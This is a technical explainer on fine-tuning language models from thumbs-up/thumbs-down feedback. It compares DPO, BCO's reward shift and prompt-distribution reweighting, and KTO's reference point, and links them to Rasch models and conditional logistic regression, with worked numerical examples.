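Statisticians have long used this conditioning step. The Rasch model, which dates from 1960 and is common in educational testing, gives a candidate of ability $\lambda$ a probability $\sigma(\lambda-\delta)$ of passing a test of difficulty $\delta$. Candidates correspond to responses, ability to the implicit reward, and passing to a thumbs-up. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) derive the Bradley-Terry model from the Rasch model by conditioning on exactly one of two candidates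 passing. They credit this derivation to Andrich in 1978. The test's difficulty cancels, just as $\delta$ does above.

Another version uses repeated trials. Two players take shots in rounds until one scores and the other misses, and the one who scores wins the contest. A player who scores 80% of the time has odds of 4 and one who scores half the time has odds of 1, so the first beats the second in 4 contests out of 5.

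Hamilton and colleagues also mention a more direct route, which treats one candidate's ability as the difficulty of the other's test. In the terms used here, DPO is a classifier loss on the preferred response alone, with $\delta$ set to the implicit reward of the rejected one, so each pair has its own boundary between good and bad.

The method closest to DPO is conditional logistic regression, which medical researchers use for matched studies. They match each person who had some event (the case) with similar people who did not (the controls). Each matched group has its own baseline odds, a constant that is not of interest. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* (Avalos, Pouyes and colleagues, 2015) shows how these constants drop out of the likelihood after conditioning on each group having exactly one case. With one control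 per case, the likelihood becomes that of an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between case and control, with no intercept and an outcome that is always "yes". Replacing the linear score with the implicit reward gives the DPO loss.

Avalos and colleagues developed their algorithm for a study of medication and road accidents. The study compared the drugs each driver took just before the crash with those the same driver took in an earlier period. A driver's habitual recklessness is present in both periods, so it cancels out. In DPO, the prompt corresponds to the driver, and whatever makes a prompt easy or hard also cancels out.

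The medical version also covers several controls, which correspond here to several bad responses. With one good response and $M$ bad ones to the same prompt, the classifier loss equals a softmax loss, $-\log\big(e^{r_w}/(e^{r_w}+\sum_l e^{r_l})\big)$, minus the logarithm of the probability that exactly one of the $M+1$ responses is good.

### Why any shift will do, and where the prompt constant goes

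Jung and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when the same constant $\delta$ is subtracted from both rewards. The proof is one line, since $(r_w-\delta)-(r_l-\delta)=r_w-r_l$ and the lemma applies as before. The proof only requires the two responses in a pair to have the same $\delta$, so the bound also holds for a shift $\delta(x)$ that varies from prompt to prompt.

The value of $\delta$ still affects how tight the bound is. Let $m = r_w - r_l$ be the margin between the two responses, and let $c = (r_w+r_l)/2-\delta$ be the height of the pair's midpoint above the boundary. Then the gap is

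$$\text{gap} = \log\left(1+\frac{\cosh(c)}{\cosh(m/2)}\right)$$

where $\cosh(t) = (e^t+e^{-t})/2$ equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. The DPO loss depends on $m$ alone, so $\delta$ and the prompt constant can only affect the gap. For a given margin the gap is smallest when $c=0$, which is why BCO puts $\delta$ near the midpoint. The gap also shrinks as the margin widens in either direction, so it rewards a policy for separating the two responses even if it has them in the wrong order. Only the DPO part of the loss depends on which response people preferred.

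The second and third rows of the table have the same margin, so they have the same DPO loss. The pair with rewards 3 and 1 might belong to an easy prompt, where both answers are good and one is better. DPO pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, each with a weight of 0.12 in the gradient (times $\beta$). The classifier loss gives the preferred response a weight of 0.05 and the rejected one a weight of 0.73, so it pushes the rejected answer down six times as hard as DPO does. Most of that push comes from where the boundary happens to lie for this prompt.

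A single response is not enough to separate the two effects. If a bad record has an implicit reward of 1, the policy may be overrating that response, or the boundary for that prompt may belong at 2. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) deals with the same problem in questionnaires, where each user has a personal tendency to answer yes and the aim is to estimate the item parameters. When a user answers yes to one of two items and no to the other, which item got the yes follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the user's tendency cancels out. A user who has answered only one item contributes nothing to the estimates.

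If every prompt had its own unknown constant, by the same reasoning a prompt with one rated response would carry no information about quality. A model can learn from such prompts under the classifier loss only because the loss uses the same $\delta$ for all prompts.

Developers who have several rated answers per prompt can avoid the assumption. Yang and Ma split each user's answers into random pairs, keep the pairs whose answers differ, and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. This discards data. If approval rates run from 10% to 90%, the answers may differ in as few as 18% of the pairs. But in their simulations, averaging the estimates from up to 50 random pairings matched and slightly beat a method that uses every possible pair.

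### What a low classifier loss does and does not guarantee

At the start of training, the bound guarantees only that the DPO loss is below 1.386, which is twice its actual value. It doesn't guarantee an improvement over the untrained model's DPO loss until the classifier loss falls below 0.693. That may never happen if the labels are noisy. For two responses to a prompt, raters would have to agree about 89% of the time before any policy could get the classifier loss that low.

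A more useful guarantee does not depend on DPO. If the policy ranks a pair wrongly, the classifier loss on that pair is at least 1.386, whatever the value of $\delta$. So if the classifier loss averages 0.3 per pair, the policy ranks at most 22% of the pairs wrongly.

But the classifier loss can fall while the DPO loss rises. Suppose training moves the rewards of a pair's preferred and rejected responses from 3 and 1 to 0.5 and −0.5. With $\delta=0$, the classifier loss drops from 1.36 to 0.95, while the DPO loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31. The classifier loss drops because the pair is now centered on the decision boundary, and the DPO loss rises because the margin between the rewards has shrunk from 2 to 1.

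The two losses can also have different minimizers. The clearest case is the one in the theorem, where a developer splits comparisons into single records. Suppose many people compare responses A and B, and 73% prefer A. The DPO loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward is 1, because $\sigma(1)=0.73$. After splitting, 73% of A's records are labeled good and 73% of B's are labeled bad, so the classifier's best logits are 1 for A and −1 for B, a difference of 2.

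If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and $\beta=1$, DPO's best policy gives A a probability of 0.73. The classifier's best policy gives A 0.88 with the best $\delta$ for this prompt, or 0.84 with $\delta$ fixed at 0. Moving from 0.73 to 0.88 lowers the classifier loss from 1.22 to 1.16 but raises the DPO loss from 0.58 to 0.66, which cancels about three quarters of the reduction in DPO loss that DPO training would have achieved.

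The classifier overestimates the difference in reward between two responses because it counts each preference twice. When a person prefers A, the records "A is good" and "B is bad" express the same choice, but the loss treats them as independent evidence. Epidemiologists get the same bias when they analyze matched data without conditioning. *Conditional Logistic Regression for Matched Sets*, a chapter of a standard textbook on the statistics of cancer research, covers this bias in its opening section. For matched pairs, the unconditioned analysis gives the square of the correct odds ratio, which doubles its logarithm, just as the classifier doubles the reward difference. The bias shrinks when a prompt has more responses. If people compare each of $K$ responses with all the others and the rewards are close together, the estimated difference is too large by a factor of about $K/(K-1)$, or 1.11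 for ten responses.

Most preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so the relevant factor is 2. In principle, the classifier loss on split pairs then behaves like DPO with half the $\beta$. Jung and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for every method, so the classifier may have had a more aggressive target than DPO in their comparisons on split pairs. It is hard to know how much this mattered, because training stops well before either loss reaches its minimum.

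Real thumbs-up data do not have this problem, because each rating is a separate piece of evidence. If two responses have approval rates of 80% and 20%, the classifier's best logits for them differ by 2.77. DPO's best rewards differ by the same amount when each pair combines a good record with a bad one. The only remaining difference is the prompt constant.

In the published version of their paper, Jung and colleagues list as a limitation that minimizing the upper bound does not necessarily minimize the DPO loss. Their abstract is less careful and describes classifier training as "effectively minimizing" the DPO loss. Their experiments fit the limitation better, since on paired data the classifier loss without a shift improved the models less than DPO did.

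### Two sets of records and one set of prompts

The theorem averages over triples, which a developer with thumbs-up data doesn't have. But no term of the classifier loss contains both responses, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average over triples splits into an average over good records and an average over bad ones. The developer can compute each average without knowing how the responses are paired.

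Jung and colleagues point out that the split makes a strong assumption that both sets come from the same distribution of triples. Their example is a model that writes well but codes poorly. Its thumbs-up records are mostly about writing prompts and its thumbs-down records mostly about coding prompts, so no single collection of triples could have produced both sets.

Suppose writing prompts supply 80% of the good records and 20% of the bad ones, and coding prompts supply the rest. An unrestricted classifier adds $\log 4 = 1.39$ to the logit of every writing response and subtracts 1.39 from the logit of every coding response, regardless of quality. These amounts would cancel in a paired loss, but in the classifier loss they push the policy to make recorded writing answers more likely and recorded coding answers less likely. The sum of the two averages also no longer bounds any DPO loss. BCO's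 second correction reweights the bad records so that the good and bad records again have the same distribution of prompts.

When the prompts do match, the bound covers more than the theorem states. The classifier loss does not depend on how the records are paired, so it exceeds the DPO loss for every way of pairing good and bad responses to the same prompt, even if nobody compared the responses directly. Some of these pairs may therefore be in the wrong order. If a lenient rater approved one answer and a strict rater rejected another, the "preferred" response may be the worse of the two, so a low DPO loss on that pair is not necessarily good.

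## The reward shift: where to put the boundary between good and bad

Zero looks like the natural boundary between good and bad responses, because every implicit reward is zero when training starts. It doesn't stay natural for long. Recall that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is never above zero. Inverting the ratio inside the logarithm shows why:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

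The last average is a KL divergence, so the average reward is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. In the toy case with responses at 73% and 27%, the rewards of 0.38 and −0.62 average −0.12.

This identity applies to the reference model's own responses, and the training data may come from elsewhere. But developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before alignment. It then imitates them, so the average reward of the *good* records should fall too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned first, DPO lowered the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries while the margin between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above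 zero.

### A pair at −2 and −4

Suppose this drift has lowered a preferred response's reward to −2 and a rejected one's to −4. At $\beta=0.1$, their log-likelihoods have fallen by 20 and 40 nats, or only 0.07 and 0.13 nats per token if each response has 300 tokens. The preferred response's reward is still higher by 2.

| | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=-3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the good response | −2 | 1 |
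| Logit of the bad response | −4 | −1 |
| Classifier loss | 2.145 | 0.627 |
| Gradient weight, good response | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Gradient weight, bad response | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| DPO loss | 0.127 | 0.127 |

With the boundary at zero, the classifier gives the good response only a 12% chance of being good. Nearly all of the gradient goes into raising that response's probability back towards its original value, and almost none into lowering the probability of the bad response, so the training step is close to plain supervised fine-tuning on the good response.

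The difference between the two weights is the net pull on the pair's average reward, which is 0.86 upwards at $\delta=0$ and zero at $\delta=-3$. DPO never has this pull because it raises one response's reward and lowers the other's with equal weight, here 0.12. When $\delta$ is midway between the rewards of a pair with margin $m$, the classifier loss is $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, so the earlier comparison with DPO at half the $\beta$ is exact up to a factor of 2.

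### Why the midpoint is best

Jung and colleagues prove that the midpoint minimizes their error term, the quantity they use to measure how tightly the classifier loss bounds the DPO loss. The proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. With the shift included,

$$e^{-(r_w-\delta)}+e^{r_l-\delta}\;\ge\;2\sqrt{e^{-(r_w-\delta)}\cdot e^{r_l-\delta}}\;=\;2e^{-(r_w-r_l)/2}$$

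The right side does not contain $\delta$, so no shift can take the error term below it. The two sides are equal when the two numbers are equal, which means $-(r_w-\delta)=r_l-\delta$, or

$$\delta=\frac{r_w+r_l}{2}$$

For the pair at −2 and −4, the error term is 7.41 at $\delta=0$ and 0.74 at $\delta=-3$.

The proof covers one pair, and a training set has many pairs with different midpoints. If all of them share one $\delta$, setting the derivative of the average error term to zero gives

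$$\delta=\tfrac12\Big(\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_l}\big]-\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r_w}\big]\Big)$$

If the rewards are roughly normally distributed, this equals the midpoint of the two class averages plus a quarter of the difference in variance (bad minus good). BCO uses the midpoint alone, which is correct when good and bad rewards have the same variance and somewhat too low when bad rewards vary more.

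### How BCO estimates the shift

BCO's shift is half the sum of the average good and average bad reward:

$$\delta=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[r(x,y)]+\mathbb{E}_{D^-}[r(x,y)]}{2}$$

Taking these averages over the whole dataset at every step would require far too much computation, so BCO keeps an exponential moving average. At each step the new $\delta$ is $\gamma$ times the old one plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the estimate from the current batch, for some $\gamma$ just below 1.

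A larger $\gamma$ makes the estimate of $\delta$ less noisy but slower to follow changes in the rewards. If a batch has four good and four bad records, and the rewards in each class have a standard deviation of 1, the batch estimate of $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.35. Averaging with $\gamma=0.99$ cuts this to about 0.025. But if all rewards are falling by 0.001 per step, the averaged $\delta$ stays about 0.1 above the true midpoint. Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* has settings for $\beta$ and for distribution matching but none for $\delta$, so a developer who wants a different averaging rate has to change the code.

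The formula gives the two classes equal weight however many records each has. If good records average −2, bad ones average −4, and only a tenth of the records are good, the formula gives −3, whereas a pooled average gives −3.8. With the same proportion of good records, 43% of batches of eight contain no good record and so give no estimate of the good average.

Ma and colleagues met this problem when they personalized a model to one user. They used other people's writing as bad records, and it far outweighs the user's own. They describe BCO's joint estimate as drifting towards the larger class, so they keep a moving average for each class and use the midpoint as the boundary at every step. They tested this on the 40 users with the longest histories. Without the moving averages, performance dropped as the ratio of other people's records to the user's moved away from 1. At a ratio of 1.5 with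 little user data, it fell below plain fine-tuning on the user's own writing. With plenty of data, the difference faded. They describe the comparison run as having no moving average, so part of the gain may come from averaging rather than from separating the classes.

### What one boundary for all prompts loses

The right boundary for a pair is the midpoint of its two rewards, and this midpoint varies between pairs. For example, the pair with rewards −2 and −4 has a midpoint of −3, while a pair on another prompt with rewards −5 and −7 has a midpoint of −6. Both pairs have a margin of 2, and BCO's shared $\delta$ for them is −4.5.

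| | Weight, good response | Weight, bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with rewards −2 and −4 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Prompt with rewards −5 and −7 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Either prompt with its own midpoint | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The shared boundary mostly lowers the bad response's reward on one prompt and mostly raises the good response's reward on the other, moving each pair's average reward towards −4.5. To the extent that the recorded responses resemble the reference model's, prompts with the same average reward have the same KL divergence, so the loss favors changing the policy by the same amount on every prompt. That is hard to justify for a prompt the reference model already answers well.

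Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, introduced direct reward optimization (DRO), the method that trains a second network to predict a value $V(x)$ for each prompt. Its loss is the squared error

$$\tfrac12\big(r^*(x,y)-V(x)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $r^*$ is the rating and $r$ the implicit reward. They show that one constant in place of $V(x)$ recovers the optimal policy if the optimal value is the same for every prompt. Otherwise the policy can be off, and their bound on the error in its log-probabilities has a factor of $1/\beta$ in front, which is 10 at the usual setting.

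They also explain why the constant matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a trainer can subtract any baseline that depends only on the prompt. In that setting, the responses come from the current policy, so the baseline's effect on the gradient averages to zero. With recorded responses it does not, and a wrong baseline biases the result. The same is true of $\delta$, so it affects the final model as well as how smoothly training runs.

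An ablation of DRO on a 770-million-parameter T5 model found a modest loss from sharing one value across each batch. According to an AI judge, DRO's answers beat the starting model's 72.1% of the time with a single value per batch and 76.6% of the time with multiple values. The multiple-value version beat the single-value one in 54.9% of direct comparisons. DRO uses a squared error on graded scores, so this result is only a rough guide to how much BCO loses by sharing a value.

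Paired losses don't need a boundary, because the prompt-level constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. In reward models, a loss fitted to individual ratings instead pulls the prompt-level term towards the average rating for that prompt, as *Poolwise* (2026) explains. A developer who wants a boundary for each prompt can also estimate it by sampling. A\*-PO, a baseline in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), begins by estimating the optimal value of each prompt this way. Sampling suits mathematics, where a program can check many attempts at the same problem, better than it suits a log of thumbs-up clicks.

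### KTO's reference point

KTO also subtracts a number from the implicit reward, but its authors chose that number for a different reason. In prospect theory, the psychology of Kahneman and Tversky on which KTO draws, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Write $z_{\text{ref}}$ for that point. The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\lambda_D\,(1-\sigma(r-z_{\text{ref}}))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\lambda_U\,(1-\sigma(z_{\text{ref}}-r))\big]$$

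The expectations are taken over all records, good and bad together. A developer can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad records by adjusting the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, which are both 1 by default.

Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that a person judges a response against everything the model might have written. KTO's reference point is therefore the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, which is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and never negative. BCO's boundary is the average over recorded responses, which tends to be negative. In the toy case with probabilities of 73% and 27%, KTO's point is 0.11 and BCO's is −0.12. KTO's choice is meant to penalize blunt changes to the policy. If a change raises the reward of a good response but also alters everything else, the KL divergence rises too, and the response's reward gets no further above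 the reference point.

Sampling from the policy during training is slow, so KTO approximates the point from the batch. It matches each prompt $x_i$ with a response $y_j$ that belongs to another record, averages the implicit rewards, and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\hat z_{\text{ref}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_j|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x_i)}\right)$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because matching ones are often unusually good or bad and have extreme rewards. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

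Jung and colleagues object to clipping the reference point at zero. KTO pushes the rewards of good responses above the reference point and those of bad ones below it, so the average reward stays near the point. If the point cannot go below zero, neither can the average, and the policy has to remain close to the reference model. This is a milder form of the upward pull on the pair at −2 and −4. With the reference point at zero, KTO gives the good response in that pair a weight of 0.105 and the bad one 0.018. With the point at −3, both would get 0.197.

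### Two gradients and the case for each

Write $z$ for the reward after subtracting the boundary. With $\lambda_D$ at 1, the extra factor in KTO's gradient on a good response is then $\sigma(z)$:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$$

| $z$ for a good response | BCO weight | KTO weight |
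|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

For bad responses, the BCO column is reversed and the KTO column is unchanged. The two losses have similar gradients for responses that the classifier already gets right and different gradients for those it gets badly wrong. Near a logit of zero, the gradients differ only by a factor of 2, which the usual optimizers largely cancel because they rescale gradients. At $\beta=0.1$, a response must fall 40 nats below the boundary to reach a logit of −4, so the difference between the losses affects outliers and the later part of training.

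Jung and colleagues recommend BCO to anyone who wants to treat all data equitably. The argument is strongest for hard problems, where a rare correct solution with a very low logit may be the most useful example in the batch.

One argument for KTO is that it is less sensitive to wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the gradient vanishes as its logit goes to plus or minus infinity. They suggest this may be an advantage, because a response labeled good that has a very low reward may be mislabeled. For example, suppose a bad response has a logit of −4 and one rater in a hundred clicks thumbs-up by accident. Under the classifier loss, that click cancels 55% of the downward push from the other 99 ratings, because its weight is 0.98 and each of theirs is 0.018. Under KTO, all 100 ratings have the same weight, so the click cancels only 1%. Ethayarajh and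 colleagues also concede that KTO may ignore examples that are hard but necessary, and they suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data as a remedy.

They also have experimental support. Replacing KTO's sigmoid with the log-sigmoid that BCO uses lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 11 points. But that variant kept KTO's nonnegative reference point. A log-sigmoid gives its heaviest weight to good responses below the boundary, so it does worst when the boundary is too high, while the sigmoid limits the damage. The ablation doesn't show how a log-sigmoid would have done with a falling boundary.

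### What the training curves show

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers, with and without the shift. The error term they recorded during training was smaller with the shift. This is weak evidence that the shift improves learning, since BCO chooses $\delta$ to make that term small.

In the KL curves, BCO and DPO reached a similar, fairly high KL divergence from the reference model, while KTO and the classifier loss without a shift leveled off at a low one. The unshifted loss and BCO differ only in $\delta$, so the shift let BCO move as far as DPO. Jung and colleagues conjecture that the smaller error term makes the model more like one trained with DPO. A more direct explanation is that a boundary fixed at zero keeps pulling the average reward back up, which neither DPO nor a boundary at the midpoint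 does.

These curves show KL divergence only approximately. Jung and colleagues estimate it from log-ratios, using the identity for the reference model's average reward, and their appendix approximates that average by half the sum of the good and bad averages. BCO uses the same formula for $\delta$, so on this reading BCO's curve is roughly $-\delta/\beta$. The approximation would be good if the reference model wrote both kinds of response equally often, but after fine-tuning on the preferred ones alone, it probably favors those. It is safer to read the curves as the average drop in the log-likelihood of the recorded responses.

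Jung and colleagues plotted KTO's reference point while training Llama-3.1-8B on Capybara, a dataset of conversations. It consistently collapsed to zero early in training. With the reference point at zero, KTO's gradient differs from that of the unshifted classifier loss only by the factor $\sigma(r)$, which is consistent with the two methods' similar KL curves and answer lengths.

Two features of the setup make this weaker evidence against KTO in general. First, the experiments began with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that after fine-tuning on the same data the estimate will quickly approach zero, so a developer can set it to zero and skip the computation. They consider the estimate necessary when the fine-tuning data were different or there was no fine-tuning, and removing it in one such case lowered their GSM8K score by 4 points. Second,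 Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, for every method on these datasets. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs 2 to 10 times DPO's rate and recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$. Some of KTO's low KL divergence may therefore come from undertraining. Undertraining is a less likely explanation for the results of the unshifted classifier loss, whose gradients are as large as BCO's.

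### Should the average reward fall at all?

The dispute over the boundary reflects a disagreement about how rewards should change during training. Jung and colleagues hold that the policy will not learn effectively from the data unless the average implicit reward falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues treat falling rewards on *good* responses as a sign that the learning rate is too high, and say that those rewards should ideally stay flat or rise. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues expect rewards to fall when the reference model has learned from the preferred responses, but warn that if every recorded response loses probability, unrated responses gain it and the model may overfit.

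Evidence from paired training suggests that a boundary at zero can help. *BPO* (2025) replaces DPO's margin $r_w-r_l$ with $\min(r_w,-r_l)$, which is large only if the preferred response is well above zero and the rejected one well below it. For the pair at −2 and −4, the new margin is −2, and a log-sigmoid loss puts all its weight, 0.88, on raising the preferred response. The classifier loss with $\delta=0$ does almost exactly the same. The new margin beat the old one under every loss function tested, with the clearest gains on the competition mathematics problems of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. A boundary at zero may help more in mathematics, where a correct solution is worth keeping probable, than in open-ended chat, where the preferred answer is only the better of two.

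Later work built on KTO has mostly kept reference points that cannot go negative. *ToolRec* (2026), which trains a model to recommend queries to users of on-device assistants, uses the expected KL divergence over the whole dataset. This is steadier than a batch estimate but still gives every prompt the same reference point. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps KTO's KL reference point for the label on a program's overall outcome.

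Unlearning, which aims to make a model forget certain text, has used a different boundary. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) includes as a baseline a variant of KTO that uses a log-sigmoid and only bad responses, which are the text to forget. It sets the boundary at the KL divergence from the reference model, measured on one fixed answer, "I don't know". As the model's predictions for that answer move away from the reference model's, the boundary rises and the loss pushes less hard against the text to forget.

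## When good and bad responses come from different data

Return to the chat service that writes well and codes badly, whose good records are 80% writing and 20% coding and whose bad records have the reverse mix. Say that the two sets are the same size. The ideal logit, $\log(p^+/p^-)$, then has two parts:

$$\log\frac{p^+(x,y)}{p^-(x,y)} = \log\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} + \log\frac{p^+(y|x)}{p^-(y|x)}$$

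The first part depends only on the prompt. It adds $\log 4 = 1.39$ for every writing response and subtracts the same amount for every coding response, regardless of quality.

The classifier is correct that users clicked thumbs-up four times as often as thumbs-down on writing. But a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt, so knowing that writing answers do well in general doesn't help it. Trying to fit the extra 1.39 also distorts what the policy learns about individual answers.

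To see how, take one writing prompt and one coding prompt, each with two possible answers, A and B, to which the reference model gives equal probability. On both prompts, 80% of the good records contain A and 80% of the bad ones contain B. The evidence for A over B is the same on both, and at $\beta=1$ the target policy gives A a probability of 0.94 on both. The policies with the lowest loss are these:

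| Probability of A | Writing prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Plain classifier loss | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| With a shift of −0.75 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| With matched prompts | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| With both | 0.94 | 0.94 |

On the writing prompt, the plain loss pushes up the probabilities of both answers, but probabilities must sum to one, so the gap between them ends up too small. On the coding prompt, the loss pushes both down, and the gap ends up too large. No single shift corrects both gaps, because the writing prompt needs $\delta=-2.14$ and the coding prompt needs $\delta=0.63$. Once the prompts match, both need $\delta=-0.75$, which is also the value that BCO's midpoint rule gives.

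### Weighting each bad response by its prompt

The first version of BCO, from April 2024, had a correction for this, which Jung and colleagues called underlying distribution matching. The bound on the DPO loss needs good and bad responses to the same distribution of prompts. A developer would therefore like to average the bad half of the loss over the prompts of the good set. Write $\ell^-$ for the loss on a bad response. Then

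$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^+}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^-(\cdot|x)}\big[\ell^-\big] = \sum_{x,y} p^-(x)\,p^-(y|x)\,\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}\,\ell^- = \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\left[\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}\,\ell^-\right]$$

So the developer can keep the bad records and multiply the loss on each by $w(x)=p^+(x)/p^-(x)$. In the example, a bad writing response gets a weight of $0.8/0.2=4$ and a bad coding response gets $0.2/0.8=0.25$. The weighted bad set is then 80% writing, like the good set. In the ideal logit, $w(x)\,p^-(x)$ replaces $p^-(x)$, so the prompt term becomes $\log(p^+(x)/p^+(x))=0$ and only the comparison between answers remains.

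Nobody knows $p^+(x)$ or $p^-(x)$ for real prompts, and estimating either one directly would be hard. The ratio is easier. Train a second classifier, which sees only the prompt, to guess whether a record comes from the good set or the bad set. If it outputs a probability $c(x)$ for the good set, and the sets have $n^+$ and $n^-$ records, then

$$\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} = \frac{n^-}{n^+}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

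Jung and colleagues embedded each prompt with a small model of 137 million parameters and fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings. This takes almost no compute compared with training the language model.

The method assumes that only the prompts differ between the two sets, so that a bad answer to a coding prompt has the same distribution under either set's mix of prompts. If bad responses came from an older model on some topics and a newer one on others, the weights would not correct for that. The method also assumes that the sets are equally large, because Jung and colleagues use the odds $c/(1-c)$ as the ratio, which is right only when $n^+=n^-$.

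With 900 good records and 100 bad ones, the raw odds are nine times too large, and the example's weights become 36 and 2.25. Whether this matters depends on how the code averages the loss. If it averages good and bad records separately, the bad half of the loss counts nine times too much. If it pools all the records, the error in the odds exactly cancels the imbalance, because the bad half would otherwise count nine times too little.

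### The 2024 experiments

In one experiment, Jung and colleagues trained StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, while varying the share of prompts that the good and bad sets had in common. This share is an imperfect measure of the mismatch that the weights correct. Two sets with no prompts in common can still have the same mix of writing and coding, and then every weight should be 1.

Their ablation is more direct, since it switches the two corrections on and off separately. A language model acted as judge and could also declare a tie, so the win rates are low:

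| Reward shift | Distribution matching | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12.18% |
| Yes | No | 13.75% |
| No | Yes | 14.84% |
| Yes | Yes | 16.16% |

Matching alone adds 2.66 points, the shift alone adds 1.57, and the two together add 3.98, close to the sum. The toy calculation would predict this, because the two corrections fix different errors. But the differences are small. If the test had 1,000 prompts, a win rate near 14% would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the gain from the shift alone could easily be chance.

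The paper also reports three variants, one using an ensemble, one using entropy and one with reversed weights, but its full method keeps the weights on the bad responses. The text gives win rates of 21.59% and 25.09%, while the table gives 14.60% and 16.16%, the latter for the full method. The gap between the two runs is 3.5 points in the text and 1.56 in the table, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

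Jung and colleagues had dropped distribution matching by the time they published at the ACL conference in July 2025, and their abstract names the reward shift as the only technique. Matching was also less necessary in the new experiments. One of the datasets, HelpSteer2, has two answers to every prompt, each with a helpfulness score on a five-point scale. They labeled an answer good if it had the top score and bad otherwise, and left out prompts whose answers tied. They list the lack of real-world benchmarks with binary labels as a limitation. The published evidence for BCO therefore does not include lopsided user feedback, the case for which they designed the matching.

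Version 1.12.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library still includes the technique, in a trainer that is now in the library's experimental part. The trainer uses it only if the developer supplies a function that embeds prompts, and Hugging Face recommends it when the prompts for good and bad responses differ a lot. By default, the trainer fits the prompt classifier on 1,024 prompts and limits every weight to between 0.5 and 10.

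With these limits, bad writing responses in the example would keep their weight of 4, but bad coding responses would get 0.5 instead of 0.25. The prompt term would then be $\log(0.2/0.4)=-0.69$ for coding, so the default settings would remove only half of the distortion for coding.

### Where the weights go wrong

The most familiar problem with weights like these is that a few records dominate. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is the number of equally weighted records that would give an about equally precise average. In the 80/20 example, 1,000 bad records have an effective sample size of 308. If the mix is 95/5 instead, the weights are 19 and 0.05, and the effective sample size falls to 55. Nearly all the signal from the bad half then comes from the 50 bad writing responses. The upper limit of 10 in TRL reduces this noise but leaves some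 distortion.

Estimating the ratio adds noise. Text embeddings often have 768 numbers, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 512 prompts perfectly, the number in Hugging Face's worked example, even if their labels are random. An unrestrained logistic regression would then assign every prompt to its own set with near certainty, which gives a weight near zero to every bad record it was trained on. Regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, prevents this, but it also pulls the weights towards 1 even where the two sets of prompts really differ. A developer can test the prompt classifier on prompts it was not trained on, and if it does no better than chance, the weights are noise.

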